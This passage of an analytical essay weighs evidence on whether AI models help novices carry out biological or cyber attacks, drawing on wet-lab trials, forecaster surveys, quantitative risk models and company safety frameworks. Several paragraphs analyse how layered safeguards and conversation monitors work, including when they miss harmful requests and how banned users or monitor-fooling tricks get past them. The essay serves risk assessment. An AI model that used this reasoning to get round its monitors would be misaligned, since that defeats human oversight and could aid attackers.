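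Before the hands-on part of this task, participants had to make a choice that required only information and a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| People with AI who | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
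| took part in the trial | 77 | |
| requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| used a workable choice in their last attempt | 29 | 48% |
| succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 attempted something that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The models had often given them incorrect advice. The group with AI also fell behind in this task at one of the 22 steps, the final one, after leading at every earlier step. Wrong advice would explain that pattern better than clumsiness, because both groups had equally little lab experience.

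If all 60 people had started with a workable choice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose well may have been more careful or better at questioning the models, and the others could have failed later for different reasons. The counts also cover only the group with AI, so they don't show how its success rate with better advice would have compared with the internet group's.

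Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial weaker evidence for the friction argument's claim that the physical stages stop novices even when information is plentiful. For this task, a large part of the obstacle was information, which is what better models are most likely to supply. The hands-on work was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices word questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find greater uplift.

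But these tests covered only the models' advice, and nobody tried the better advice in a laboratory. In 2025, most participants who avoided the early mistake still failed at the hands-on part. At the success rates in the table, perfect advice about this one choice could get at most about a third of participants through the task. Newer models may also give better help with the hands-on part, or make new mistakes at steps the 2025 participants never reached, and only another laboratory trial could show which.

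A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gives some idea of what happens when novices get past the points where they are stuck. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine three-day task to ten staff members who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about one time in four.

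After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five without AI had also finished, but the individual attempts they describe add up to two. According to a figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, one more person finished with AI than without, which fits a total of three.

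Experts in the trial helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what novices can do alone. The help may also have hidden some of AI's effect by solving problems for the internet group that a model might have solved. The trial does show that people with no experience can often complete a short laboratory task when someone competent steps in at the right moment. A model that could give that kind of help would be much more useful to a novice than one that only writes instructions.

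In the Los Alamos team's early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### From good answers to working experiments

The study by Zhang and colleagues and the trial by Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, so newer AI does not explain the gap between their results. One reason for the gap is that a novice at the bench has to notice and describe a problem before a model can help, whereas in a written test the question writers have already done this.

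Novices also have trouble knowing when an answer is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. A confident mistake loses only one question on a written test, but in a laboratory it can waste days of work, and the person may never trace the failure back to the wrong answer.

In the bench trial, heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the one task where enough people succeeded to compare them. Two-fifths of the group with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could read images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a movement or a healthy sample looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more confident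 that it would have helped them.

Current models still struggle with some decisions that experienced biologists make routinely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks built from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the agent saw what the scientists knew at a certain point and had to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria came from what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the only good choice.

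The agents tested in LabBench interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and they did better with a one-sentence hint. So they seem to have had the knowledge but not recognised when to use it. An experienced biologist could often supply that hint, but a novice usually couldn't. This gives some support to the argument that skilled people will benefit from AI first, although LabBench tested agents on their own and didn't measure how much they help people.

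A survey of 637 scientists suggests a similar limit. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes the survey report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, but about 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

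Those are people's impressions, and scientists spend part of their week on tasks an attacker could skip, such as writing and applying for funding. But the growing backlog is what we would expect if AI speeds up thinking about experiments more than doing them. If so, an attacker could plan faster, but the lab work would take just as long.

### What nobody has tested

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab, though critics of novice trials worry most about this group. The planning trials suggest that AI helps trained biologists plan, but much of their time in the lab goes into work that advice cannot speed up.

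Such a trial would be harder to run than the one with novices. METR's post notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, roughly what developers spend on a leading set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

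That pace makes it hard to judge the next two years. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. By December 2026, the models its participants had used were well over a year old. METR's post recommends a new trial about every six months, with quicker written tests in between. Each trial could build on the last, because researchers now know roughly how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about.

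No bench trial has covered a whole project either. Hong and colleagues tested the tasks separately, so participants never had to use the product of one task in the next. Participants also could not study at home or ask another person for help, as a real attacker could. But a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as finding a laboratory, and nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences.

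The trial used unfiltered models, which complicates the comparison with ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that prevent it from doing certain high-risk biology tasks. Someone who doesn't bypass them should therefore get less help than the trial's setup would allow. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the novices gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That study used 2025 models, and the researchers inferred difficulty from what participants wrote, so a person whose questions never triggered a refusal would count as having had none.

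Newer wet-lab results may come from AI companies. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for models more capable than Beam. If those trials include an internet-only group and last long enough for a reasonable number of participants to finish, they could show whether the better advice from 2026 models helps people complete laboratory work.

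## Whether published risk estimates account for friction

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check a risk estimate against the outcome, so an estimate can leave out friction for years without anyone noticing. Active Site's laboratory trial allowed a partial check because researchers collected forecasts of its result in advance.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of novices would complete the core sequence of tasks.

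| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 12% forecast for the internet-only group may have been right, because the result among its 76 people is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. The 27% forecast for the AI group fits its result much less well. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did.

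The virologists were furthest off, mostly because they expected many beginners to succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Perhaps people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is to learn, which would be a clear case of neglecting friction. But the sample included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

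The comparison supports a narrow conclusion, which METR's post also draws, that experts expected mid-2025 models to help more with laboratory work than they did. It doesn't show that the forecasters ignored friction, because they would have made the same prediction if they had overrated the models' advice instead of underrating the difficulty of the laboratory work. The participants' notebooks later showed that bad advice accounted for much of the failure on one core task. The result also can't show whether the forecasters allowed enough for materials and discovery, which the trial didn't test. And because all 77 forecasts were about a single trial, they provide only one test.

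### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so none of these figures is a probability of misuse alone.

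Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The 15 who had best predicted the trial's result went from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters' answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's predictions by then, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

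The survey also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found more success with AI. The median was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Those three figures lie close to a straight line, and on that line about 0.2% of risk would remain even if no novice ever succeeded. So the forecasters seem to have attributed most of the present risk to something other than novices with AI, presumably accidents and people who already have the skills. (This is a rough reading, since a median needn't match any one person's reasoning.)

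The Forecasting Research Institute, which was behind this survey, had asked a similar question in another study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, according to the study's abstract, and rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

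That is a fivefold increase in estimated risk. In the later survey, a fivefold gap between novices with AI and novices without it only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. The comparison is rough, because the participants differed and some of the other capabilities in the 2025 study may have been closer to laboratory work. But if experts do react more strongly to a model's test scores than to what people achieve in the laboratory, they should do the opposite, because laboratory results already include some of the friction that a written test leaves out.

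Anyone answering such a question has to account for skill, materials, motive and discovery together, so two people who both say 0.3% might disagree about all four.

### A biological model with separate terms

Righetti (2025) makes these judgements separately in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, estimates the annual probability that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would spread. Multiplying by a sixth term, the number of deaths, gives the expected harm.

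Righetti puts the probability at 0.15% a year without further help from AI, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning, he estimates that the probability would rise to about 1% (0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The death figures are averages over many years with no epidemic and a very few with an enormous one. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Because they had seen his analysis, their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

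In this model the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. The risk rises less because Righetti assumes that motive is less common among the people AI would add than among trained biologists. Someone who thinks motive is equally common in both groups can change that one number and recalculate the risk, which a single overall forecast would not allow.

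The Active Site trial, which Righetti later co-authored, provides some evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached the threshold in his scenario. Most participants were science students, and their results are compatible with AI raising success rates by at most about six percentage points, less than the ten he supposed. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks and used easier tasks than those in his scenario, which weakens this evidence.

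### Stage-by-stage models of cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to quantify an attack chain is a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks ranging from amateur fraud to state espionage. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

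Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each ATT&CK tactic that the attack requires. Each chance assumes that the attacker has passed the previous step. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages, because passing nine steps is stronger evidence of an attacker's ability than passing one. In the earlier example of strong and weak attackers facing ten steps, conditioning only on the previous step gives a 15% chance of finishing, but the correct figure is 31%. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by modelling attackers of different ability separately.

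The calculation also includes some retries. The number of attempts per year covers fresh starts, and when an attacker uses the same tactic several times in one attack, the experts give a single combined estimate. The risk models leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks and assume that attackers have full use of an AI model's abilities, with no working safeguards, and both choices raise the estimates.

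With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models, but none of the four factors was consistently responsible for the increase. Estimated damage fell in the other two models, partly because the estimators thought that AI tools of the time might mislead attackers who were already skilled. The rest of the debate mostly overlooks the possibility that a bad assistant adds friction. However, part of the fall was an artefact of estimators giving narrower ranges than the ones they started from.

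Most of those estimates came from a language model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model to play five different experts. Where both groups made estimates, the humans predicted much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The team calls its numbers illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them.

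The experts also had to judge how far success on two sets of hacking problems would carry over to each step of an attack, including steps that those problems don't resemble. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, members of the project concede that this is probably the main limitation. A critic there guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. That would avoid multiplying a dozen small errors together, but the 200-fold range in the epidemic survey suggests that direct questions don't resolve much of the uncertainty either.

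Even with perfect inputs, this model would not distinguish catastrophic risk from many smaller losses, because it estimates expected cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar attack and a thousand certain thefts of $1 million each have the same expected cost of $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare extreme losses need separate treatment.

The framework that Rodriguez and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind measures the cost of attacks, not their probability. Much as economists track inflation, evaluators would keep a "basket" of typical attacks and record how much AI reduces the cost of each stage. In the framework's first application, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest, and the team judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result, from early 2025, is now outdated. The method has aged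 better because it directs attention to the stages that used to be expensive. But a fall in cost creates risk only if somebody wants to take advantage of it, and the framework doesn't account for how many people do.

Two GovAI reports from July 2026 consider damage closer to a catastrophic scale. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Righetti split the risk from self-spreading malicious programs into capability, willingness and damage. They asked a small group of experts and forecasters to suppose that AI had given one scarce skill to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

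The other report, by Matthew van der Merwe in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, uses a much higher threshold of harm, a US blackout that affects around 100 million people for about a week. Van der Merwe puts this four orders of magnitude beyond any cyberattack on a grid so far. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that figure, since the imagined blackout would be about 12,000 times as large in customer-hours. A model fitted to ordinary intrusions provides very little information about an event that far outside the record.

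| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Where friction enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Probability of a human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | Each forecaster's overall judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probability of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Each forecaster's overall judgement |
| Righetti | Probability of a deliberate epidemic caused by one person or a very small group | Any one year | Separate terms for skill, discovery, motive and spread |
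| Murray and colleagues | Expected damage from each of nine types of attack | Any one year | Chance of passing each necessary step; attempts per year |
| *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* | Probability of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage | 2026 | Separate terms for capability and willingness |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Cost of each stage, with no probability | None | Time, skill and success rate at the costly stages |

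Neither Righetti's biological model nor SaferAI's cyber models have a separate term for how long an attack takes. This omission can matter a great deal over two years, though it hardly matters over many. Righetti's scenario adds about 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, or 1.7 over two years. Suppose the new capability arrives on the first day and every attacker then needs 18 months to prepare, a figure chosen only for illustration. Attacks could happen only in the last six months, so the added risk over the two years would be about 0.4 points. An annual rate describes a world in which preparation is already under way, so applying it to the first year after a new model's release will overstate the risk.

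### How the companies get from tests to a judgement

AI companies have mostly used thresholds instead of probabilities to decide whether to release a model. If tests suggest that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Murray and colleagues object that one can't tell from such a rule how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether that is enough.

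OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds. In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. In cyber, it reaches High if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws.

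The biology threshold is defined by finished work, so it accounts for the friction of skill. But METR notes in its post that a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is far too little for a laboratory trial, so the company has to judge from quicker tests whether a novice could finish the work. The cyber threshold can be met by either a whole attack chain or a single ability. The second option makes sense if the worry is a skilled attacker who can already do the rest.

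In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the higher level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

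"Cannot rule out" is a sensible basis for precautions, but it isn't an estimate of risk. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do these things, and it gave no probability that anyone would use the model to cause a catastrophe. Where the tests left doubt about how much friction remained, the company assumed the worse case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and rewritten in February 2026, now requires Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* says these appear every three to six months, and that Anthropic had become less certain about when a model crosses a threshold. Unlike a threshold, such a report can account for friction explicitly. It also leaves more to the company's discretion, and Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility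 as the new policy's basic design principle.

The assumption that an attacker needs help over many steps is easiest to see in the safeguards. The plans Anthropic described in October 2024 had four layers. One controlled who got access, and another filtered conversations as they happened. The other two worked partly after the event, by reviewing completed conversations and by responding quickly when somebody found a way around the filters. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the safeguards the company had built met its own standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

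Reviewing a conversation afterwards does little against someone who needed one answer and already has it. It is much more useful against someone who will be back tomorrow with another question. Suppose a monitoring system notices 5% of harmful requests. A person who makes one request goes unnoticed 95% of the time, while a person who needs a hundred goes unnoticed about 0.6% of the time. Safeguards like these therefore depend on friction, and they get weaker as models improve enough to give the same help in fewer exchanges. They are also weaker against skilled users, who need less help to begin with. (The calculation assumes that each request carries a separate risk. A trick that reliably fools the monitor would work a hundred times as well as once, and a banned user may simply open another account.)

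### High scores and old trials

When models did worse than experts on biology tests, a company could cite the low scores as evidence that a model was not dangerous. METR's post explains that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer rule much out. But high scores don't show that a model is dangerous either. Treating a high score as a completed attack ignores the equipment, the hands-on work and the chance of getting caught. The trial forecasts show how far off that assumption can be, even when the equipment is free.

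The opposite error is to treat the trial's result as a lasting limit, and the forecasters may have made it right after learning the outcome. Parry and colleagues asked them what would happen if somebody repeated the trial with newer models. For the AI group, the median prediction was 7% in 2026 and only 11% in 2030, compared with the actual 5.2% in 2025. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back. People who have just overestimated something often overcorrect, and the survey's organisers note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. The forecasters could still be right if hands-on skill is the real obstacle.

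A trial can also understate what the models it tested could do. METR's post suggests that participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. An attacker using a 2025 model in 2027 could benefit from the extra practice and the new tools.

How quickly a trial goes out of date depends partly on open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the best open-weight model in cyber, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first session to its published result. If a cyber trial of the best closed model took that long, anyone could probably download a model with similar scores before the result came out. A finding that the closed model's safeguards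 had kept novices from succeeding would by then be weak evidence of what novices could do.

Epoch AI's estimate of the delay before open models match closed ones is for cyber, and the delay in biology could be different. In May, Epoch AI estimated a delay of four months for general capability. Both estimates compare benchmark scores, and an open model that matches an older closed one on tests may still be worse at a long intrusion.

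Running a new trial about every six months, as METR's post proposes, would help, but only for releases that a company can reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its owner can tighten the safeguards the same week, but nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
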